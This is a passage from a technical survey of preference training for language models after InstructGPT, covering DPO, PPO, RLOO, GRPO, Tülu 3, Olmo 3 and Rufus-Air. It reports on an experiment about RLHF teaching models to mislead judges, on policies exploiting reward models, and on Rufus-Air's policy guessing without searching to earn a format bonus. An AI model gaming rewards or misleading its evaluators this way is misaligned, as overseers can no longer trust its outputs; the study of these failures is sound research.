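The researchers then reran the story task with three main changes. They used a model that can read longer texts, gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy give its reasons before its answer.

| Setup | Accuracy before PPO | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 52% | About 50% |
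| Corrected | 49% | 72% |

Reward and accuracy rose together in the corrected run. The researchers attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't support so strong a claim. When they removed the full stories again but kept the new model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower than in the corrected run, but it did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text was therefore not enough to cause the failure in the new setup, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have helped prevent it.

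The researchers list other limits. They corrected only one of the experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. They also had to adjust the learning rate and the KL penalty for the new model. Each run took eight GPUs for about three days, so their academic budget did not allow many repeats. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and they note that this has happened in real products, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

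In their reply, the original authors defended the setup as realistic. They said that popular libraries such as trlX commonly cut long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They said they had kept the story from the reward model because real judges don't have time to check a long document, and that earlier studies had also used judges who couldn't read the whole text. Their critics answered that the judges in those studies had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper doesn't mention the cuts or the missing stories.

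The reply is reasonable for the judge, since people often approve answers they can't check, but it doesn't justify cutting the policy's text. A policy that hasn't seen the evidence can only guess, so the experiment can't show whether it would have misled people when it could have answered correctly. The cleanest test would keep the original model and restore only the missing text, but Llama 2 can't read the longer stories in full.

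## Replacing PPO with simpler methods

PPO worked outside OpenAI, but a team had to fit four networks in memory and get dozens of details right. From 2023 onward, many open projects chose methods with fewer parts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model, no value network and no text generation during training. Leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO are still reinforcement learning but need no value network.

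### Deriving DPO

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same equation in the opposite direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

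The incomputable $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When the team put this expression into the model for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms canceled:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

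This formula predicts people's choices from a policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and call $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Applying maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

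It is the usual reward model loss, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected response 0.37 times as likely. The log-ratios are then +2 and −1, and multiplying them by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose the preferred response 57 percent of the time, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, the prediction was 50 percent and the loss was 0.693.

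To predict a probability of 73 percent, the log-ratios would have to differ by 10, which changes the relative odds of the two responses by a factor of 22,000. If each response has 200 tokens, changing the probability of each token by about 2.5 percent is enough.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update is $\beta$ times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, which is 0.043 in the example and would be 0.057 if the log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

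"Direct Preference Optimization" also proved that, under mild assumptions, any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model can be represented by a policy, so dropping the separate reward model loses nothing in principle. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat existing methods on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

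### What DPO saves and what it gives up

With 7 billion parameters in each network, PPO's four networks take about 252 GB of memory, not counting activations. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, which take 126 GB. Because DPO trains on fixed responses, a program can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and then remove that model from memory. DPO also avoids generating responses during training, which usually takes most of the time in RLHF.

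Unlike PPO, DPO does not train on fresh responses from the current policy. If training introduces a new fault, such as repeating the question, no comparison in the dataset penalizes it. The Atari experiments of 2017 had a similar problem when people gave all their labels at the start. Rafailov and colleagues recommend comparing responses from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets of other models' responses. For that case, the researchers suggest first fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses, which brings the reference model closer to the data. PPO can also train on prompts that nobody has labeled, since the reward model can score any response.

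Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss of 0.554 as +2 and −1, although in the first case both responses have become less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has judged. Some researchers therefore add a supervised loss on the preferred response.

DPO also usually has only one label per pair and treats it as certain. As with a reward model trained on unanimous votes, every update widens the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, and the loss keeps falling without reaching a minimum.

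### Zephyr

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, October 2023) showed that a small team at Hugging Face could train a chat model with DPO and no human annotation. The team started from Mistral 7B, an open-weights base model from the French company Mistral. They fine-tuned it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4.

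A first model, trained on all 1.47 million supervised conversations, used capital letters incorrectly and tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team therefore filtered the data down to about 200,000 conversations. Each training experiment typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions from one to ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat, an RLHF-trained model from Meta with ten times as many parameters, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. On the version of AlpacaEval without a length correction, Zephyr beat text-davinci-003 90.6 percent of the time and Llama 2 Chat beat it 92.7 percent of the time.

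The team also trained Mistral 7B with different combinations of the steps, using one pass through the data for each step:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised, then supervised on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without the supervised step, the model failed to learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns. The third row shows that imitating UltraFeedback's preferred responses did not help, so DPO's gain must have come from contrasting them with the rejected ones. Tunstall and colleagues describe this gain as large on both tests, but on AlpacaEval it was only 0.4 points, with a standard error of more than a point. The released model went through three passes of DPO. After the first, it ranked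 essentially every training pair correctly, a clear sign of overfitting, yet further passes improved its test scores.

GPT-4 rated Zephyr's training data and also judged its tests, and the team warns that GPT-4 favors models that learned from it. Zephyr was much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and programming. The team did no safety training, and when asked to write a scam text message, the model wrote one and added a disclaimer.

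Other developers soon used DPO for well-known open models, including the Allen Institute's Tülu 2 and Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct. In *RLHF roundup*, a mid-2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert called the DPO models of autumn 2023 the last major breakthrough in open post-training.

### Comparing DPO and PPO on the same data

Zephyr scored higher than Xwin-LM, an open PPO model of the same size, but the two differed in more than their training algorithm. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied one component at a time. They started every run from Tülu 2 13B, a supervised model built on Llama 2, and evaluated the resulting models on 11 tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The starting model averaged 56.8 across these six categories.

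They first applied DPO to 14 preference datasets. The average score ranged from 51.5 with the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The Arena votes reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which suggests that visitors often preferred the more toxic answer. Size mattered less than quality, and HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons did as well as Anthropic's 158,530. Scores for factual knowledge stayed within about a point of the starting model's on every dataset.

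Two experiments with UltraFeedback help explain its success. GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores gave better results than using the overall score (61.0 compared with 60.3). Training on responses from only the strongest, middling or weakest models in the pool gave nearly the same results, so accurate judgments seem to matter more than excellent responses.

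To compare DPO and PPO, the team used five datasets and reduced the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons each. It trained DPO directly on these comparisons. For PPO, it trained a reward model on them and had the policy respond to the same prompts, so both methods used the same labels.

| Dataset | Judges | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | Website users | 56.7 | 57.3 |
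| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Visitors | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better than DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. Switching from the worst of these datasets to the best raised DPO's score by 6.3 points, nine times as much. PPO's advantage was largest in programming (2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. The published averages have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise.

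Larger reward models helped PPO less than the team expected. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the gain from picking the best of 16 responses from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but PPO's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of PPO's improvement came from school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53 to 58 percent. When the team also gave PPO prompts from the mathematics test's training set, accuracy reached 62 percent, compared with 46 percent for the starting model. DPO can't use such prompts until someone has collected and compared responses to them.

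Ivison and colleagues recommend PPO with a large reward model for the best results, but they can't fully explain its advantage. They observed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may account for part of it. They also suggest that fixed data may limit how much DPO can explore. Lambert, one of the paper's authors, wrote on a slide for a talk that July, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why" (Lambert, 2024, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*).

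Lambert gives more reasons for caution in his newsletter, Interconnects. People at large companies had told him privately that PPO beat DPO by well over 5 percent on average, but he didn't know which tests they used. The team's early attempts to use PPO on base models other than Llama 2 had been less successful. The PPO models also did well on AlpacaEval despite being, in his words, "extremely yappy and a little unhinged". The experiments therefore support a small advantage for PPO on one family of models, and PPO needed much more computation, though the team did not measure how much.

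### Reinforcement learning without a value network

PPO uses a value network to predict the expected reward. A simpler way to estimate it is to sample several responses to the same prompt and average their scores.

This idea goes back to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole response as one action and changes the parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

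where $b$ is a baseline. A response that scores above the baseline becomes more likely and one below it less likely. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradients of the log-probability average to zero over the policy's own responses. A good baseline makes individual updates much less noisy, however. If every score lies between 8 and 10, a baseline of zero makes REINFORCE push up every response it samples, good or bad.

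Leave-one-out REINFORCE, or RLOO, samples $k$ responses to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of it. Arash Ahmadian and colleagues proposed this method for RLHF in 2024. The same year, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek published group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

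$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives four responses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6. Their average is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.60 |

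In a group of four responses, each RLOO advantage is 4/3 of the difference between the score and the group average, so choosing between the two baselines has the same effect as changing the learning rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more. It gives scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, so a prompt whose responses barely differ has as much influence as one whose responses differ widely. With RLOO, the first set of scores would have a hundredth of the influence of the second. If all the scores in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt under either method.

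GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and also divides each response's contribution by its length, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the longer answer is penalized a tenth as much, so training does less to discourage long mistakes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) left out the division because of this kind of bias, and found training less stable when they included it.

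Removing the value network reduces the memory needed for 7-billion-parameter models from 252 to 140 GB. But the policy has to generate several responses to every prompt, and generation is the slow part of training. Every token in a response also gets the same advantage, whereas a value network can show where a response went wrong.

Direct comparisons of these methods are limited. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), GRPO earned higher rewards than PPO and RLOO on a harmlessness dataset. The result comes from one dataset and an AI model supplied the rewards, so it doesn't establish a general ranking.

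### How much fresh responses matter

RLOO and GRPO are online methods: they learn from responses the policy writes during training. DPO normally learns offline from a fixed dataset, but it can also use new responses. In iterative DPO, the policy periodically writes new responses, a reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt, and DPO trains on these pairs. In fully online DPO, this happens at every training step. Researchers can therefore keep the loss fixed and change only how recent the responses are.

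Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and an open reward model scored the responses to real users' chat prompts. The offline version learned from responses that the starting model had written and the same checker or reward model had judged.

| Training | Mathematics problems solved (Math500) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled, GPT-4o as judge |
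|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO with new responses every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, and both did much better than offline DPO. Refreshing the responses every 10 steps worked almost as well as refreshing them at every step. For mathematics, even every 100 steps was enough, but training for chat was unstable at that interval. Using fresh responses mattered far more here than the choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's.

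The chat result may overstate the benefit. Training went through the 1,000 chat prompts more than 40 times, and the online versions received new responses and scores on each pass, so they learned from many more judgments. The reward model also favored long responses, and responses grew longer during training. The length-controlled test should remove part of that effect.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the gap. If the base policy rarely writes excellent responses, a dataset of its responses contains few excellent ones. As the policy improves, more of its new responses are good, so later comparisons become more informative. The paper proves that learners restricted to the base policy's responses can face an exponentially larger overhead.

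In the newest controlled comparison, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026), Zhang, Zhou and Cai give part of the credit to the reward model. They relabeled Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters using offline DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO. The iterative version's own reward model was trained only on the same dataset and started from the same supervised model as the policy. The optimizer, learning rate and batch size were also the same.

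Iterative DPO performed best at both sizes. This is surprising because a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it learned from, though it can make better use of them. On newly generated responses, the separate reward model predicted the true preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. The researchers conclude that fresh responses only partly explain iterative DPO's advantage.

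They used this finding to improve offline training. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the dataset and uses its predicted probabilities as labels, mixed with the original ones. If the reward model predicts that 70 percent of people would prefer a response, the loss from that prediction is

$$-0.7 \log \operatorname{sigmoid}(\Delta) - 0.3 \log \operatorname{sigmoid}(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. This loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0.85$, so training has no reason to keep widening the gap. Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO and took 42 percent less training time. Their controlled experiments used small models and a reward model as the final judge, so they leave open how people would rate the difference.

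The Meta and Pythia experiments are compatible. Meta's offline version used a strong separate reward model but still did much worse than the online versions, so the lack of a reward model can't explain that gap.

Fresh responses can also do harm when the reward model is unreliable. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, compared offline and online DPO using the same external reward model. Offline DPO improved on its baseline and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline and varied more. The study attributes the difference to online training repeatedly exploiting the reward model's biases, whereas offline training uses that model only once, to build the dataset. This is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, and generating new responses without collecting new human judgments doesn't prevent it.

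Results also depend on the model and the task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on school mathematics problems with the same software. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0 percent of the test problems, supervised fine-tuning 54.4 percent and DPO 49.1 percent. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over tokens, was last at 38.7 percent. At 7 billion parameters, in a comparison that did not include GRPO, SimPO was first at 85.8 percent, ahead of DPO at 83.9 percent. Li attributes the reversal to size, though part of it came from how well the models followed the required answer format.

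Li also compared DPO with 19 alternative losses at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better. On a harder mathematics test that the models had not trained for, the main methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Developers will therefore usually gain more from better data or a better base model than from a new variant of DPO.

### How open recipes choose

Open developers now often use both kinds of method. DPO suits general chat, where developers have large public collections of comparisons and no program can decide which answer is better. GRPO and similar methods suit mathematics and programming, where a program can check each new answer. For example, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes apply DPO before reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Large companies combined methods too. Llama 3's post-training used supervised fine-tuning, rejection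 sampling, PPO and DPO, according to a statement from Meta that Lambert quotes.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide some evidence for putting the checked tasks last. Training on chat alone reduced their model's mathematics score from 47.4 to 35.0 percent, and training on mathematics first and chat second left it at 33.3 percent. Training on chat first and mathematics second brought it to 54.7 percent and also raised the AlpacaEval score, from 62.8 percent after chat training to 71.9 percent. Mixing both tasks in every batch also worked, scoring 57.3 percent on mathematics and 65.6 percent on AlpacaEval. All of these runs used online DPO, so they don't show whether one algorithm is better than another.

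A developer with little computing power can still do well with offline DPO. If a good reward model is available, refreshing the responses every few steps gives most of the benefit of online training, and other machines can generate the next responses in parallel. Full online training makes the most sense when the reward is hard to exploit, such as a reliable check of a mathematical answer.

### Whether this replicates InstructGPT

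None of these models reproduces InstructGPT in the strict sense, which would require OpenAI's private data and base model.

Whether a replication without PPO still applies InstructGPT's method to new data depends on the algorithm it uses. RLOO and GRPO come close when they use human demonstrations, human comparisons, a reward model and a KL penalty, because they then replace only PPO's way of estimating advantages. DPO differs more. It has the same theoretical optimum as InstructGPT's objective without pretraining gradients, but it merges steps 2 and 3 and normally removes the fresh responses that step 3 depended on. A successful DPO model therefore confirms that comparisons are useful, but not that OpenAI's reinforcement learning step works. Zephyr departs from the method even more, because language models wrote its demonstrations and made its comparisons.

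If replication only means matching the behavior by any means, these methods have largely succeeded. Zephyr followed instructions about as well as a much larger RLHF model when GPT-4 was the judge. Experiments by Ivison and colleagues also address whether reinforcement learning was necessary, which the InstructGPT paper left open. On UltraFeedback, PPO raised the average score by 5.4 points over supervised fine-tuning, and DPO raised it by 4.2 points using the same comparisons. For that model and those tests, most of the benefit came from the preference data and did not require PPO.

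## Complete open pipelines and what they still lack

In 2022, CarperAI's coalition planned to rebuild all of InstructGPT in public. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made a more sustained attempt with its Tülu models.

### From Tülu to Tülu 3

The first Tülu, in 2023, was LLaMA with supervised fine-tuning on public datasets such as FLAN and OpenAssistant. Tülu 2, later that year, started from Llama 2 and added DPO on UltraFeedback. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, acknowledge that such open models did well in chat tests but lagged in mathematics and following precise instructions. They also point out that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena in November 2024 had publicly available post-training data.

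Tülu 3 has four stages: collecting prompts, supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The supervised stage uses 939,344 prompts. Of these, 100,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots and the nearest open equivalent to the customer prompts behind InstructGPT. Tülu 3 excludes ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's data, because the users who posted those conversations had not agreed to their use in training.

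Public datasets contained too few problems for some skills, so the team had GPT-4o write more. Each request included one of about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. Without such variation, a model tends to repeat the same few problems. GPT-4o also wrote most of the missing responses. OpenAssistant and No Robots, two collections of chat responses written by people, make up less than 2 percent of the examples.

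To measure what each kind of data contributed, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with one kind left out at a time. Removing the problems written for imaginary people lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 72.8 to 53.6. Removing the mathematics data lowered its score on school mathematics from 76.2 to 64.1, and removing WildChat lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4 to 7.5 percent.

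The base model mattered at least as much. After training on the same supervised data, Llama 3.1 8B solved 31.5 percent of the problems in MATH, a harder mathematics test. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, whose pretraining included extra mathematics, solved 56.4 percent, more than the 53.7 percent that Llama 3.1 70B solved.

Small technical differences also affected the results. When only the random seed changed, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The team traced a persistent gap in performance to the way a popular software library averaged the loss. If a program processes a 100-token response and a 900-token response together, every token counts equally, but if it processes them separately and then averages the two losses, each token in the short response counts nine times as much as one in the long response. The team avoided the problem by adding up the losses instead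 of averaging them.

For DPO, the team built preference pairs in the same way as UltraFeedback, with some newer models in the pool and GPT-4o as the judge. Including answers by Tülu 3's own supervised model improved the results. The team used a version of the DPO loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

$$L = -\sum \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x, y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x, y_l)}{|y_l|}\right),$$

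where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response.

Length normalization prevents a long response from building up a large implicit reward through tiny changes in the probabilities of many tokens. In an early test on UltraFeedback, length-normalized DPO raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3, while ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and PPO 55.5. But the team tried six settings of length-normalized DPO, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and only two of PPO.

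### Verifiable rewards

Tülu 3's last stage replaces the reward model's score with a reward based on a program's check of the response. The response receives a fixed reward $R$ if the program finds it correct and zero otherwise. Lambert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They used PPO on mathematics problems with known answers and on instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs.

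The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective shows how far such training can go. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{R/\beta}$, before rescaling. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the best policy therefore solves it with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{R/\beta}}{p\, e^{R/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $R = 3\beta$, the solve rate on a problem rises from 20 percent for the reference model to 83 percent for the policy. The rate can't change if $p$ is 0 or 1, so RLVR needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. It also rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning if the program checks only the final answer.

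| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, school mathematics | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B model, average of 12 tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405B model, average of 10 tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

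DPO brought most of the improvement. RLVR mainly improved the skills it trained, and it helped the largest model most, raising its MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell after DPO and again after RLVR.

Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models are a good comparison for Tülu 3 because they start from the same base models. Tülu 3 beat them by about two points on average at all three sizes. At 70 billion parameters, the whole lead came from AlpacaEval and the safety tests, and Meta's model was ahead by an average of 0.3 points on the other ten tests. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, and GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in Tülu 3's training data, so some of the gain there may reflect similar judgments by the two GPT models. Still, the open recipe matched Meta's private one on most skills.

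### Olmo 3

Tülu 3 was open only from post-training onward. In November 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is open from the start of pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe six training stages for the version that reasons before it answers:

| Stage | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, with a new collection of academic PDFs | General language ability |
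| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code and factual questions |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including many long PDFs | Texts of up to 65,000 tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Synthetic examples with long reasoning | Step-by-step answers |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse responses | Reasoning beyond what imitation taught |
| RLVR | Mathematics, code, instructions and general chat | More reliable answers |

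Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning. Its base model was therefore trained on many examples of the behavior that GPT-3 had to learn in post-training, so comparing post-training methods on the two would be misleading.

The DPO pairs follow delta learning, which Scott Geng and colleagues published in 2025. In delta learning, a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when the better one is no better than what it could write itself. Ettinger and colleagues report gains from all three post-training stages. They say DPO improved reasoning further than supervised fine-tuning could and prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

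Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, updated in December 2025, reports that the team continued the 32-billion-parameter model's last stage, reinforcement learning, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think, gained more than 5 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions of unfamiliar kinds.

Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weights model trained on about six times as many tokens. It scored lower than Qwen on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science (57.5 to 67.3), and on a programming test (83.3 to 90.2). Its largest lead was on IFBench (68.1 to 37.3), but members of the Olmo team created that test.

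Ai2 published the data for every stage, the intermediate and final models, the training and evaluation code, and the training logs. It also released small samples of the pretraining and midtraining data for groups with less computing power. These releases allow experiments that open weights alone don't. Some studies found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were unrelated to the right answers. This may be because their earlier training data included the test problems, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Ai2 therefore applied RLVR directly to Olmo 3's base model, using prompts screened against all the earlier data, and released the results as Olmo 3 RL-Zero.

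### Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air, published in September 2026, extends checkable rewards to agents, which act through tools such as a command line or a search engine. Chang and colleagues trained one model in eight successive stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model beat GLM-4.5-Air, the base model developer's own finished model, on IFEval and AIME but not on GPQA. The table gives one test targeted by each later stage.

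| Stage | What gives the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Programs that run the code on tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a language model | Multi-challenge | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | A program that checks the final state of a database | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
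| Coding agent | Software tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A language model | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A learned reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages from basic to advanced skills, and from rewards that are hard to exploit to those that are easy to exploit. RLHF comes last because a learned reward model is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage leaves the policy less time to do so. Instruction following comes early, even though a language model supplies part of its reward, because the policy could already follow most instructions and so had little room to exploit that model.

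In the search stage, the policy at first received a small bonus for answering in the right format, and it learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool uses for any positive reward.

Chang and colleagues report that this order of training stages worked, but don't claim it is the best. They did find that instruction training improved the model more after the reasoning stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages can still undo earlier gains, because every stage changes the same parameters. The SWE-bench Verified score, for example, had risen to 67.8 but was back at 65.6 in the final model.

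Most stages left out problems that the current model nearly always solved, and several also left out those it never solved. The formula above shows why. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores, so a small grading error by the judge can count as much as a real solution. In the search stage, the model scored higher without the division at every check on held-out questions (55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7).

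The RLHF stage used no new human judgments. It used the prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset without the preference labels, and scored responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that anyone can download. Training with GRPO and a length penalty raised the creative writing score by 14 points, but it remained below GLM-4.5-Air's 60.3. This was the only reported test on which Rufus-Air scored lower than GLM-4.5-Air. Amazon ran most of the agent tests in the software it had used for training, which may have favored its model.

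### Apertus and Nemotron

Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing center CSCS. The group says it documents the training data, code, weights, methods and alignment principles so that others can reproduce the model. It also says it respected requests to keep text out of the training data and removed personal information. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and cover more than 1,000 languages.

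Openness came with some loss of ability, at least at first. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus solved 36 percent of the MATH problems and Olmo 3.1 Think solved 96 percent, although that Apertus model did not reason at length before answering. Apertus 1.5, which the group behind it announced in October 2026, adds reasoning.

Nvidia releases the weights of its Nemotron models along with large datasets that other developers can use separately, including web text for pretraining and several post-training sets. Amazon's team used two of the post-training sets, both licensed for commercial use, for supervised fine-tuning of Rufus-Air. One of the two contains prompts from chatbot users and programming contests, with solutions by DeepSeek's R1 and critiques by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Developers can therefore use Nemotron data with another company's base model, as Amazon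 did, whereas Apertus offers a single model with its whole development history.

### How far the recipes have moved from InstructGPT

| | InstructGPT | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3, closed | Llama 3.1, open weights | Olmo 3 Base, fully open | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, open weights |
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 by contractors | 939,344 from public datasets, GPT-4o and other models | Synthetic examples with long reasoning | About 9 million from 17 public datasets |
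| Preferences | Contractors' rankings | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings | Pairs built to differ in quality | Scores from a downloaded reward model |
| Algorithms after supervised fine-tuning | PPO-ptx | DPO, then PPO on checked answers | DPO, then reinforcement learning mainly on checked answers | GRPO and a related method, GSPO |
| Human labels | All demonstrations and rankings | A small share of demonstrations, no preferences | Few, if any, in the preference pairs | No new ones |
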